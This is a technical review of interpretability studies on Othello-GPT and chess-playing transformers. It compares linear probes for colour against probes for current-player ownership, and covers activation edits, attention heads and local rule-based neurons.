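An accuracy of 75% sounds like partial knowledge of the colours, but most of it comes from the empty squares. Othello starts with 4 discs, and each move adds one. Over the 59 moves that the network reads, the board holds 34 discs on average and has 30 empty squares, which is 46.9% of the total. A probe that recognised every empty square and tossed a coin for the colour of every disc would score

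46.9% + ½ × 53.1% = 73.4%.

Li and colleagues write that always guessing "empty" is 52.95% accurate, and they give its error rate in a footnote as 47%. Based on the arithmetic, these figures appear to be swapped, with the guess right about 47% of the time and wrong about 53%. Garg measured an accuracy of 46% for this guess. The difference matters because if 53% of the squares were empty, the coin-tossing probe would score 76.5%, and the linear colour probe would look worse than chance.

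The same sum can be run backwards. If a probe recognises all the empty squares, its total score gives its accuracy on the discs alone:

| Probe and best score | All squares | Discs only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on empty squares, coin toss on colour | 73.4% | 50% |
| Linear colour probe, Nanda and colleagues | 75.0% | 53% |
| Linear colour probe, Li and colleagues | 79.6% | 62% |
| Nonlinear colour probe, Nanda and colleagues | 98.7% | 98% |
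| Linear ownership probe, Nanda and colleagues | 99.6% | 99% |

The figure in the last column would be slightly higher for a probe that missed some empty squares. The two linear colour probes were fitted to the same network, and neither comes close to identifying the colours accurately. The papers do not explain why one did better than the other.

The random network fits this account too. A linear probe classifies 73.3% of the squares correctly from it, almost exactly the score you would get from knowing only which squares are occupied. Each token stands for a square, so even random weights can preserve that information. According to Nanda and colleagues' figures, training on 20 million games raised the linear probe's colour score less than two points above this level.

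### Who placed the disc, and who owns it now

A disc first belongs to the player who placed it, and many discs still have the same owner several moves later. A probe could therefore get some labels right from the record of who played where, without any information about flips, so that record is a harder baseline to beat than a coin toss. This matters particularly for the relative result, because its high score might come more from that record than from a representation of the board.

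Garg measured how far such a record goes. He described each square by features that never simulate a flip: where it is, how many moves have passed, whether anyone has played there, how long ago, and whether the player now to move or the opponent placed the disc. This is the board as it would look if nobody ever turned a disc over. He took eight positions from each of 1,000 random games and fitted a linear classifier per square to these features, to the network's activations, and to both together:

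| Labels | Placement features | Activations | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.767 |
| Mine/theirs/empty | 0.808 | 0.986 | 0.989 |

With colour labels, the activations do slightly worse than the placement features, and adding them to the features doesn't improve accuracy. With ownership labels, the activations raise accuracy by 18 points. The moves fully determine the board, so the best possible score is 1, and the probe with ownership labels closes about 93% of the gap between the flip-free baseline and that limit. The linear probe with ownership labels therefore captures the flips, which are the hard part of tracking an Othello board.

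The colour baseline is handicapped too. Its features identify the player who placed a disc in relative terms (mine or theirs), and a linear classifier cannot convert that into a colour, just as a linear probe cannot convert ownership into colour. When Garg used a more flexible classifier on the same features, the colour baseline rose to 0.80. The linear colour probe compares even less well with this higher baseline, so the handicap does not affect the conclusion.

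His nonlinear colour probe reached only 0.892, well below the roughly 98% in the earlier papers. He had far fewer training positions, about 4,700 per square, and he treats his probe scores as lower bounds, so we can learn little about the network from the lower score. But the linear ownership probe reached 0.986 with the same small amount of data, which shows a practical advantage of using the right labels.

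### Editing the board by addition

If the network stores ownership along directions, a push along one of them should be enough to change a disc's owner. Nanda tried this first on a handful of boards. He reversed the mine-minus-theirs component for one square at a single layer, and the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. The edit was imperfect, as some newly legal moves rose only to a log-probability of around −4, compared with about −2 for a normal legal move and −11 for an illegal one. He also had to adjust the strength of the push, and in one case the layer, and he called this the weakest part of his work.

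Nanda and colleagues repeated it systematically with the setup of Li and colleagues, using 1,000 test positions. They added the probe's direction for the desired label at each layer they edited. These are the average errors per board:

| Change to one square | No edit | Gradient descent with the nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the disc to the other player | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
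| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.10 means a mistake on at most 5 boards in 100. Nanda and colleagues describe the two methods as equally effective, and the gap between 0.10 and 0.12 is too small to support a stronger claim. But the linear method replaces several steps of optimisation with one addition, which gives the edit much less room to make the network do something it never normally does. Removing a disc worked even better, although no Othello game empties a square. The edits still worked after move 30, with 0.112 errors against 1.988.

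The low error rate is also evidence that the network encodes discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white, because the edit uses the same "mine" direction whether Black or White is to move. If that direction stood for black, the edits would have failed on White's turns, and the average error could not have been as low as 0.10, provided that the 1,000 positions include a fair mixture of both players' turns.

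Nanda and colleagues don't report errors separately for the two players, and they don't report the matching test with directions from the linear colour probe. That test would be a good control. If the network uses the relative code, pushing along the pooled black direction should do little to change a disc's owner, because that direction hardly distinguishes the two players' discs.

Like the edits made by gradient descent, these edits have to cover enough layers to work. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers use information from before the edit and may also partly undo the change.

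### The same result in newly trained networks

All of these results come from a single set of weights. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained new networks on random games, including one with the same eight layers and eight attention heads per layer. They call black and white the old labels, and mine and yours the new ones. They reasoned that the new labels should suit the network better because the rules for a legal move only require you to know which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. These are the accuracies of their linear probes, in per cent:

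| Layer | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

The eight scores that Hazineh and colleagues obtained with the new labels match those of Nanda and colleagues, in order, to within 0.1 points. This match makes it unlikely that the relative code was an accident of one training run. It also supports moving the ownership column in the earlier table, because Hazineh and colleagues label their first score as layer 1. They also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, as Nanda and colleagues had.

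Their edits showed that an accurate ownership probe is not enough to show that the rest of the network uses the labels at that point. For each edit, they took two possible next moves in a game, played one, and altered the activations to match the board the other would have produced. If the edit worked, the network's predictions should resemble those that follow the other move. Editing worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes there are almost perfect. In a single-layer network, the ownership labels were also easy to read, but editing them made no difference.

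In a second replication, the student research report *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin treated passes more carefully. He trained a network of the same design on 5 million random games, with a separate token for a pass. He labelled discs as mine or theirs according to which player was actually to move, which he notes is "more subtle than just switching every other state". His linear probes were more than 97% accurate from layer 5 onwards, so the relative code doesn't depend on labels that simply alternate.

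Baldwin found that editing a single layer could be enough if he tuned the edit's strength, but that an edit could also affect squares he had not meant to change. In one case he changed the corner disc on A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves. The probe's directions for A1 and its diagonal neighbour B2 overlap, so the edit also flipped B2, and the network wrongly gave a low probability to a move that depended on B2. He could not tell whether the overlap was in the network itself or came from the probe, which may have learned that neighbouring discs are correlated.

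He also replaced the whole board at once. He inverted the probe to calculate a complete set of activations only from a list of empty, mine and theirs labels, and substituted them for the network's own activations after a given layer. In roughly 28,000 tests, this worked best after layers 4 and 5. In his worked example, the network still separated legal moves from illegal ones on the new board, although its predictions were not perfect. The later layers can still get information about the real game through attention, but the inserted activations were evidently enough to redirect most of the predictions.

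Baldwin's test of the turn is especially relevant to choosing between the two codes. A linear probe could tell whether Black or White was to move with more than 99% accuracy, so a nonlinear probe has access to the turn, the second ingredient that Nanda's guess requires. Baldwin then shifted the activations from "white to play" to "black to play". If the network stored colours and used the turn only when choosing a move, this would change the moves it predicted as legal but leave the decoded colours unchanged.

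The decoded ownership labels stayed the same at first, then changed over the next few layers as the network rebuilt the board for the other player. In one example, with the edit after layer 1, nearly all the predicted moves fitted the new player, with two mistakes. Edits in later layers had to be stronger. This suggests that the network uses whose turn it is early on to compute who owns each disc, then relies on the ownership labels.

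### What was left of the nonlinear claim

Nanda and colleagues write that their results "do not contradict" the earlier paper but add to it. Most of the original account survives. The network computes the board from a list of moves and uses it to make predictions, and the simpler probes and edits strengthen both claims. Li and colleagues were also right that the labels they tested are not linearly encoded, since no linear probe recovers black and white across both players' turns. Their mistake was to conclude that the board representation as a whole was nonlinear, when the network encodes each disc linearly as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

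The relative results are also narrower in scope, because they all come from networks trained on random games, while the original paper also studied a network trained on championship games. The championship network had the weaker board representation, with a best nonlinear error of 9.4%, and none of these follow-up studies fitted an ownership probe to it. It trained on far fewer games, so these figures do not show whether strategic play or the shortage of data weakened its representation.

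Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the obvious labels for someone looking at an Othello set, and a probe can test only the labels a researcher thinks of. They add an analogy from Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers. Suppose a network that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents distance squared, the quantity in Newton's law. In their view, which of the two counts as the natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

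Colour (black or white) and ownership (mine or theirs) describe the same board, but only ownership has a direction in Othello-GPT's activations that a linear probe can read on every turn and along which a researcher can push the activations to change the predicted moves.

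## How Othello-GPT works out whose disc is whose

Probes show that Othello-GPT's activations record who owns each disc, but they don't show how the network works out the owner from the list of squares played. As long as the players alternate, a move's position in the list shows who placed the disc, so the network then has to correct for flips.

Take the opening used earlier and add two moves, so that the game runs Black c4, White c3, Black d3, White e3. Black's d3 flips d4, and White's e3 flips both d3 and e4. The table compares the true labels with those you would get from placement alone, ignoring flips:

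| Square | Who placed the disc | After d3 (White to move), by placement | After d3, true label | After e3 (Black to move), by placement | After e3, true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | White | mine | mine | theirs | theirs |
| c4 | Black | theirs | theirs | mine | mine |
| d3 | Black | theirs | theirs | mine | theirs |
| e3 | White | empty | empty | theirs | theirs |
| d4 | white at the start | mine | theirs | theirs | mine |
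| d5 | black at the start | theirs | theirs | mine | mine |
| e4 | black at the start | theirs | theirs | mine | theirs |
| e5 | white at the start | mine | mine | theirs | theirs |

The record of who placed each disc gives the wrong owner for one disc after three moves and for three discs after four. These errors affect which moves look legal. After e3, Black can play d2 because d3 is theirs and d4 is mine. The placement record reverses both labels, so a network that relied on it would miss the move.

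### Which squares hold a disc

The network first has to find the occupied squares. Each token names a square, and a disc never leaves the board, so the network only has to carry every past move forward to the current token. The research note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces this in a game where B3 is the 30th move. It finds that the B3 token's starting vector marks the square as just played, and that some attention heads in the first layer pass this on to other positions.

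An attention head multiplies an earlier token's vector by two learned matrices, V and O, and adds the result to the current token's vector, scaled by an attention weight. For a move m with starting vector E(m), the head therefore writes a multiple of

played(m) = E(m)·V·O.

Nanda and colleagues compared this vector with their probe's "empty" direction for the same square. They expected the two to point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity near −1, and the average across the 60 playable squares was −0.862. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.035, according to *From States to Dynamics*. The weights alone thus show that the first layer writes "not empty" for the squares in the move list.

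Before the first attention heads act, the "empty" probe on the model's activations correctly classifies 76.8% of squares as empty or occupied. After they act but before the first feed-forward network, it correctly classifies 98.9%.

Nanda and colleagues also looked at which heads carry information about a single square, A4. They took 4,569 partial games that included a move to A4, replaced that move with another that kept the game legal, and measured how each head's output changed the probe's estimate that A4 was empty. Different heads were responsible depending on which player had moved there.

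### Heads that read one player's moves

In the first layer, heads 4 and 7 attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and heads 1, 3 and 8 attend only to the opponent's moves. After move t, the opponent has made moves t, t − 2, t − 4 and so on, and the player whose turn it is has made moves t − 1, t − 3 and so on. Each head therefore switches between odd and even moves whenever the turn changes.

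In the example, a "theirs" head at the third token reads moves 3 and 1, Black's d3 and c4. At the fourth token, a "mine" head reads those two moves, and the "theirs" head reads White's e3 and c3. If the "mine" head writes "mine" for the squares it reads and the "theirs" head writes "theirs", together they produce the table's placement column. The four starting discs have no tokens, but their original owners depend only on whose turn it is, which the network can get from the length of the list.

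A head can do this without any colour label. Suppose each token's vector contains a number p, which is +1 for odd moves and −1 for even ones. An attention score multiplies something computed from the current token t by something computed from an earlier token s, so it can take the form

score = −β·pₜ·pₛ.

This score is high when one move is odd-numbered and the other even-numbered, which means that s was played by the side to move. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so with β = 3 each of those moves gets e⁶, or about 400, times the weight of an opponent's move. Reversing the sign gives a "theirs" head. The attention head would then multiply colour by turn to get ownership, which a linear probe cannot do. This is one possible way to build such a head. The published evidence shows where the heads attend, but not which weights make them do it.

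Hazineh and colleagues found the same kinds of head in their own eight-layer network. These are the shares of attention heads they classified as reading one player's moves, in per cent:

| Layer | "Mine" heads | "Theirs" heads | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 99.5 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 87.3 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 87.4 |
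| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 21.7 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 26.7 |

They write that the first four layers contain nothing else, but their table leaves 37.5% of the heads in the first layer and 25% in the second unclassified. They describe the categories as rough, but in both networks five of the eight heads in the first layer are one-player heads. Most of the classified heads in the last two layers attend to the first move of the game or to the most recent ones.

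One-player heads also appear in a single-layer network. Hazineh and colleagues found that even a network with one layer and one head predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, so a network can usually predict a legal move in random Othello without representing the board accurately.

### Correcting the owner after a flip

Garg's baseline, which uses placement alone, was right for 81% of squares, while the ownership probe of Nanda and colleagues reached 90.9% after the first layer. The two figures come from different samples, but the gap suggests that the network already corrects for some flips in its first layer.

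Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Most squares do not flip on any one move, so a probe that never predicted a flip would still have high accuracy. They therefore reported F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted flips that are correct with the share of actual flips that the probe detects. The scores at successive points in the network were 74.8, 85.8, 91.6, 94.8, 96.4, 97.1, 96.8 and 96.3. Like the ownership scores, this series probably starts after the first layer.

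In the relative code, a disc that has just been flipped is always "theirs" for the player about to move, because it now belongs to the player who just moved. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses the "flipped" direction by choosing a disc that had just flipped and subtracting that direction from the activations. If the network relied on that direction alone, its predictions should then fit a board on which the disc had not flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a 71% reduction. Their direct edits of ownership reduced errors by 96%, so the "flipped" direction matters but cannot be the network's only source for the new owner.

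*From States to Dynamics* isolates the effect of a single flip by comparing two possible moves from the same position. For example, suppose White owns d4 when Black is about to make the third move. If Black plays d3, d4 turns black and is still "theirs" now that White is to move. If Black plays e6 instead, which flips only e5, d4 stays white and becomes "mine". The comparison uses 1,000 such pairs, taken from moves 10 to 34. Both games in a pair have the same earlier moves. One then continues with a move that flips only the chosen disc, and the other with a move that leaves that disc alone and isn't on any line through it.

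The probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "theirs" differed between the two continuations by an average of 13.98 (95% interval 13.86 to 14.10), a factor of more than a million in odds. The network thus distinguishes discs that flip, which keep their label after the move, from untouched discs, which switch between "mine" and "theirs".

### Why changing every label adds no work

Relabelling every piece on every turn would take Stockfish a lot of extra computation, because it keeps a running sum for the board and updates it after each move. Othello-GPT is a transformer and has no such sum to update. It gives each new token its own vector and passes that vector through the same eight layers, whether the latest move changes two labels or nearly all of them.

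At earlier tokens, a layer can read only what the layers below it computed. When the network processes White's e3, its first layer therefore cannot start from the finished board that its last layer produced for Black's d3. Nanda and colleagues point out that applying each move's flips to the previous finished board would take as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to work out the effects of many moves in parallel.

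A network that uses black and white would also have to recompute the board, so the same argument applies to it. Recomputation means the relative code needs no extra computation, but it doesn't make that code need less than the absolute one.

The middle layers can still use partly finished boards from earlier tokens, but each board is labelled from the viewpoint of whoever was to move at that token. A "theirs" head reads tokens t, t − 2 and t − 4, where the side to move was the same as now, so it could copy their labels directly. A "mine" head reads tokens t − 1 and t − 3, where every label is reversed, and its fixed matrices could swap them all at once. A head that weighted both kinds of token equally would mix correct labels with reversed ones. This could explain why one-player heads remain so common up to the sixth layer, long after the network has recorded who placed each disc. Neither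 group tested this explanation.

### Many rules for small parts of the board

If the network can't replay the game move by move, it may calculate the flips by adding up many local rules, each of which covers a few squares and is right most of the time. This explanation, proposed in 2024, is called the "bag of heuristics".

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule makes sense because the player who took A4 is now the opponent. If the move brackets a line of discs ending at D4 or beyond, B4 and C4 flip to the opponent, and D4 either flips too or was already theirs.

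But the rule checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not who owns them. Suppose B4 was already the opponent's, C4 is mine, and A4 was legal because of a line in another direction. Nothing in the row flips, yet the rule still pushes C4 towards "theirs", and other parts of the network have to correct the error. The note argues that the rule operates across all games. It offers as a natural hypothesis from this example that the network works out the whole board using many such rules, but leaves verification for later.

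In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for rules systematically by training a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activation. The inputs were the label of every square (mine, yours or empty), the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each prediction used at most four yes-or-no tests. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

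One of their example rules, written in ordinary coordinates, is "C1 is empty, D2 is theirs and E3 is mine", which makes C1 a legal move. Describing the rule by colour would take two versions, one for each player's turn, as with the neuron that Nanda examined.

The trees had no input for whose turn it was, so their success is evidence for the relative code. Suppose a neuron switched on whenever C1 was empty, D2 was white and E3 was black, regardless of whose turn it was. If both turns were equally common, the neuron would be on in half of the positions where C1 was empty and D2 and E3 were labelled "theirs, mine", and in half of those where they were labelled "mine, theirs". A tree given only these labels could explain less than half of the neuron's variation. The trees explained well above that limit for the 913 neurons, so simple colour detectors of this sort cannot account for them.

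Singh and colleagues then tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each playable square, they chose two different lines that could make it a legal move, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons that matched the first. The move's score fell by 1.61 in positions where only the first line made it legal, and by 0.72 where only the second did. The difference was larger for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block, where the scores fell by 1.85 and 0.68.

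Even on those 48 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in only 34% of the first group, compared with 8% of the second. In most cases, other parts of the network still promoted the move. Singh and colleagues also note that trees for single neurons cannot capture the circuits, described in separate research, that carry changes of ownership from one token to later ones. The local rules therefore explain only part of how the network keeps track of owners.

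Late in the game, the network may not need the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's predictions separated legal moves from illegal ones. From around move 30, the predictions were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the probe, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when they counted only the squares that make each legal move playable. They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough by then, because an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move.

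### Erasing the owner and probing again

Adding up many rules could leave the network with several copies of the same label. To look for a second copy, Singh and colleagues fitted a probe for each square after the sixth layer, using 50,000 games, and reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 others. A probe with three labels depends only on the differences between its three sets of weights, which span two directions, so they erased the information it used by setting the activations' components along those directions to zero. A new probe trained on what remained was 33% accurate, and they concluded that the representation of the board is unique.

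A probe with no information would score 33% if all three labels were equally common in the test. In ordinary games, however, about 47% of the squares are empty, so a probe that always answered "empty" should do better. Singh and colleagues do not mention balancing the labels, and their initial 99.4% matches the score that *From States to Dynamics* reports after the same layer on unbalanced positions. If the labels were unbalanced here too, the new probe did worse than always answering "empty", and its low score may reflect a problem with the fit rather than a lack of information.

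Such a complete collapse would be surprising even with balanced labels, because erasing the direction a probe reads doesn't always erase the information. Suppose one activation holds r + m and another holds m, where r is +1 or −1 and m is another quantity between −0.4 and 0.4. A probe can read r perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first. Erasing that direction leaves the sum of the two, r + 2m, and its sign still gives r.

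The test also provides little evidence about a separate colour code, which a linear probe for ownership would miss. It would be more informative if it reported accuracy separately for discs and empty squares, and used newly trained probes for both ownership and colour.

### One set of directions for squares and another for owners

An ordinary linear probe treats "c4 is mine" and "d4 is mine" as unrelated facts, with one direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and label. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* tests whether these directions share parts. Its probe learns one vector rₛ for each square s and one vector f_c for each label c. It also learns a linear map that turns the activations x into a matrix B(x), and it scores each combination as

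score(s, c) = rₛᵀ·B(x)·f_c.

The probe uses the same "mine" vector for every square and the same c4 vector for all three labels. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, it has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes, and still reaches about 99% accuracy. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with an ordinary method gives only 85%, so the saving comes from separating squares from labels, not just from general redundancy in the probes.

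Two numbers per label are enough because only the differences between the three scores matter. In the fitted probe, one axis separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates the discs of the side to move from the opponent's. High accuracy doesn't determine the lengths and angles of the label vectors, because the map from activations to B can compensate if they are stretched or tilted. *From States to Dynamics* fitted the same kind of probe and found that an angle between label vectors changed from 131 to 105 degrees between training runs, with no change in accuracy.

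The square vectors provide firmer evidence about the network. About 60% of the squares with vectors nearest to a given square's vector are also its neighbours on the board, far more than in two control probes. One control used boards with randomly chosen labels, and the other used ordinary boards with Othello-GPT's activations replaced by a random code. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 3% and 24% in the controls.

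Edits made with the factored probe change the predicted moves almost without error, even when they alter several squares at once. The paper shows that combining separate square and owner vectors describes the activations well, but it explicitly does not claim that Othello-GPT itself builds the board this way. It also used only relative labels (mine and theirs), so it adds detail to the relative code without testing it against black and white.

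### What happens after a pass

Everything above assumes that the players alternate, and an unrecorded pass breaks that assumption.

The released network has a pass token, according to Nanda, but the token never appears in the 990,623 random games in the *From States to Dynamics* collection. Each game lists exactly 60 moves, and a pass shows up only as two moves in a row by the same colour. This collection is separate from the original 20 million training games, but Garg likewise reports that the network's input does not mark passes.

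The tensor-product paper describes its labels in terms of odd and even timesteps, as Nanda and colleagues do, so an unrecorded pass would reverse them. *From States to Dynamics* instead replays every game with Li and colleagues' board program, which tracks whose turn it is, so its labels follow the player who is actually to move.

The one-player heads face the same difficulty if they rely on odd and even positions. Suppose White cannot answer Black's move 41, so Black also plays move 42 and White plays move 43. It is now Black's turn. A "theirs" head that reads every second token picks up moves 43, 41, 39 and so on. Move 43 was White's, but the earlier ones were Black's. The heads would initially assign discs placed before the pass to the wrong player and those placed after it to the right one.

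Swapping all the labels would not repair this mixture. To correct it, the network would have to work out that White had no legal move after move 41, which would first require working out who owned many of the discs at that point.

Garg found that nearly all of the network's predicted moves after a pass were legal, which suggests that it usually works out whose turn it is. When a player has to pass, only the other player has legal moves, so a network that strictly followed the move count would have no legal move to predict. On later turns, some squares may be legal for both players, so a legal prediction does not always show that the network has identified the right player.

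But the model could make correct moves even if its ownership labels were still reversed, because the last layers could compensate. Overall probe scores can't show whether the labels are reversed either. Probes reach about 99.4% accuracy after the sixth layer whether their labels are based on odd and even moves or on replaying the game. The two sets of labels disagree about every disc after one unrecorded pass. If both probes read the same directions, they can score this well only when such positions are rare, at most about 1.5% of the total, and then even a complete reversal would barely lower the average.

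None of these studies reports a direct test, which would fit a probe to games without passes, apply it to positions after an unrecorded pass, and compare its predictions with both sets of labels. When it measures flips, *From States to Dynamics* excludes pairs with a pass next to the chosen move, because a pass would reverse the expected label. The conflict does not arise for Baldwin's network, because its input records each pass.

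## Chess models trained on game records

The evidence for a relative code in Othello comes from networks trained on random games. Li and colleagues' network trained on championship games represented the board much less accurately. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this network had seen too few games. He turned to chess because human games are plentiful, and trained on 16 million from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the Othello championship set.

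### A model that reads one character at a time

Karvonen's model, Chess-GPT, is a transformer that receives a game record as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. Each token is one of the 32 characters in its vocabulary. "Nf3" gives the type of piece that moved and the square it reached, but the network must infer from the rest of the record which player moved and where the knight came from.

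Karvonen trained an 8-layer model with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer model with 50 million. Both have a residual stream of 512 numbers, like Othello-GPT. The smaller model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and scored 46% against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, which plays at about 1300 Elo. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the same opponent. Memorised games can't explain these results, because in a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

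He then fitted a linear probe for every square after every layer. Each probe classifies its square as empty or as one of six piece types for either side, which makes 13 labels. He used 10,000 games to fit the probes and another 10,000 to test them. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model, compared with 74.7% and 75.0% for the same networks with random weights.

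The random networks score so well because most squares are empty and many pieces have not moved yet. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* uses a harder test for the 8-layer model, which ignores empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares. On this test the linear probe's F1 score is 0.98, against 0.26 with random weights, so Chess-GPT encodes where pieces are after they move.

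### "My" pieces and "their" pieces

In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post that preceded the paper, Karvonen writes that the model uses a "my / their" board rather than a "black / white" one. He guesses that this is because the model learns one "program" for predicting a move from a position and reuses it for both players.

Karvonen's main probe scores cannot support this claim, because he fitted one set of probes to White's turns and another to Black's, and within each set the mine/theirs and black/white codes coincide. Relative labels do not require two sets of probes, although Karvonen writes that they do. Nanda and colleagues fitted a single Othello probe to both players' turns by swapping the labels on alternate moves.

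The blog post's technical notes contain one test that could distinguish the codes. Karvonen fitted a colour probe to the activations at every move, and it classified 86% of squares correctly. In the same post, probes fitted to one player's turns scored between 98.0% and 99.2%, depending on the model, and probes on random networks scored about 71%. He does not say which model or layer the 86% comes from, and the later paper omits the figure.

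A relative code would produce this kind of drop, because pooling the two players' turns under colour labels makes opposite directions cancel. But the drop could also come from where Karvonen read the network's activations. He read them at the period after the move number for White's turns and at the space after White's move for Black's turns. A pooled probe has to use the same weights for both characters, and the network may arrange its activations differently at each, whatever code it uses. If it stored "white pawn on e4" along unrelated directions at periods and spaces, separate probes would do well and a pooled one would do worse, even though the network encoded pieces by colour.

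A pooled ownership probe, which Karvonen does not report, would distinguish between these explanations. If the network uses the relative code, this probe should score nearly as well as the separate probes. If the change of character causes the colour probe's poor score, the pooled ownership probe should do about as badly.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* nevertheless describes colour probes for chess as "unsuccessful", citing Karvonen's paper, which contains no colour score. "Unsuccessful" is too strong, because the colour probe in his blog post scored 86%, well above the random baseline. The dictionary-learning paper's own measurements cannot settle the matter either, because it takes activations only when White is about to move.

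The paper's main method could in principle find the code without anyone choosing labels. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers then try to interpret each feature by looking at when it is active. The paper reports that the features typically describe the board from the view of the player to move, as in "my king is pinned". With White always to move, however, "the white king is pinned" would fit the same positions. The paper does not report how many features follow ownership when the turn changes.

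### One colour probe for both players

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models on six sets of games. The model most similar to Chess-GPT was trained only to predict the next token in about 16 million Lichess games. Balogh and Jelasity then froze this model and fitted one linear probe to its last-layer activations after every completed move by either player, with pieces labelled white or black throughout. Karvonen mentions this kind of probe only in passing. On 15,000 new games, the probe classified 97.0% of squares correctly.

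This model's accuracy of 97.0% leaves about 1.9 wrong squares per board, while Karvonen's probes leave 0.3 to 0.6, so Balogh and Jelasity are generous to call it comparable. They also describe some of their accuracies as higher than Karvonen's, but those all come from models that learned to predict the board along with the next token. That training rewards the network for making colour easy to read, so the higher scores are not evidence of which code a network learns from moves alone.

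The jointly trained models show that a transformer can hold the absolute code linearly. The one trained on Lichess games reached 100.0% after rounding, and its *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain its token predictions are, was almost the same as that of the model trained only on moves (2.1581 compared with 2.1577).

The 97.0% also hides a weaker result for pieces, because empty squares are easier. Balogh and Jelasity therefore report accuracy on squares that contain a piece or where the probe predicts one. This was 91.8%. Every mistake falls on such a square, so the two error rates, 3.0% and 8.2%, imply that these squares make up about 37% of the board. Applying that share to Karvonen's early scores gives a rough comparison:

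| Linear probe | All squares | Squares with pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, 16-layer network with random weights | 70.6% | about 20% |
| Karvonen, colour, both players' turns | 86% | about 62% |
| Balogh and Jelasity, colour, both players' turns | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| Karvonen, 16-layer Lichess model, one player's turns at a time | 98.6% | about 96% |

In Othello-GPT, linear colour probes correctly classified only about 53% to 62% of discs. Karvonen's colour probe appears to perform similarly, but Balogh and Jelasity's performs far better. Their model seems to encode a good deal of colour information in a form that a linear probe can read on every turn.

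Piece positions could explain some of that success. A king on g1 is nearly always white, and so is a pawn on e2. A probe can therefore guess the colour from a piece's type and square, even if the network stores ownership but not colour. Position is much less informative in Othello, because either player can own a disc on any square.

Models trained on random chess games help show how much the colour probe could be relying on a piece's location, since pieces wander more widely when nobody is trying to win. In a model trained on 10 million random games, the probe was still right on 88.1% of pieces. Location still gives some help, because pawns cannot move backwards even in random games. Nobody has measured how much it helps, but location would have to predict colour very well to explain that accuracy by itself.

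The same shortcut makes Karvonen's 86% harder to interpret. A probe that recognised every empty square and every piece type, but guessed colour at random, would score about 82% on boards like these. A network that encoded only "mine" and "theirs" should allow a higher score, because the probe could also guess colour from the square. The 86% is only slightly above the random-guess figure, so something besides ownership labels, such as the two different characters, may have lowered it.

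None of this rules out a relative code (mine and theirs) in Balogh and Jelasity's models. Balogh and Jelasity did not test for one with ownership labels, and a network can store both a relative code and an absolute one (black and white).

### A third study that avoids the comparison

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a chess model on 94 million Lichess games. They considered relative labels but rejected them because White and Black play chess with very different strategies. That difference is a reason to expect a network to need colour, but they did not test this.

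They divided each full move into five phases (White's starting square, White's destination, Black's starting square, Black's destination, and promotions) and fitted a separate set of probes for each. Except in the rare promotion phase, each set covers only one player's moves, so the mine/theirs and black/white codes coincide again. The probes classified 95% of squares correctly after layers 7 and 8, and 94% after the last layer.

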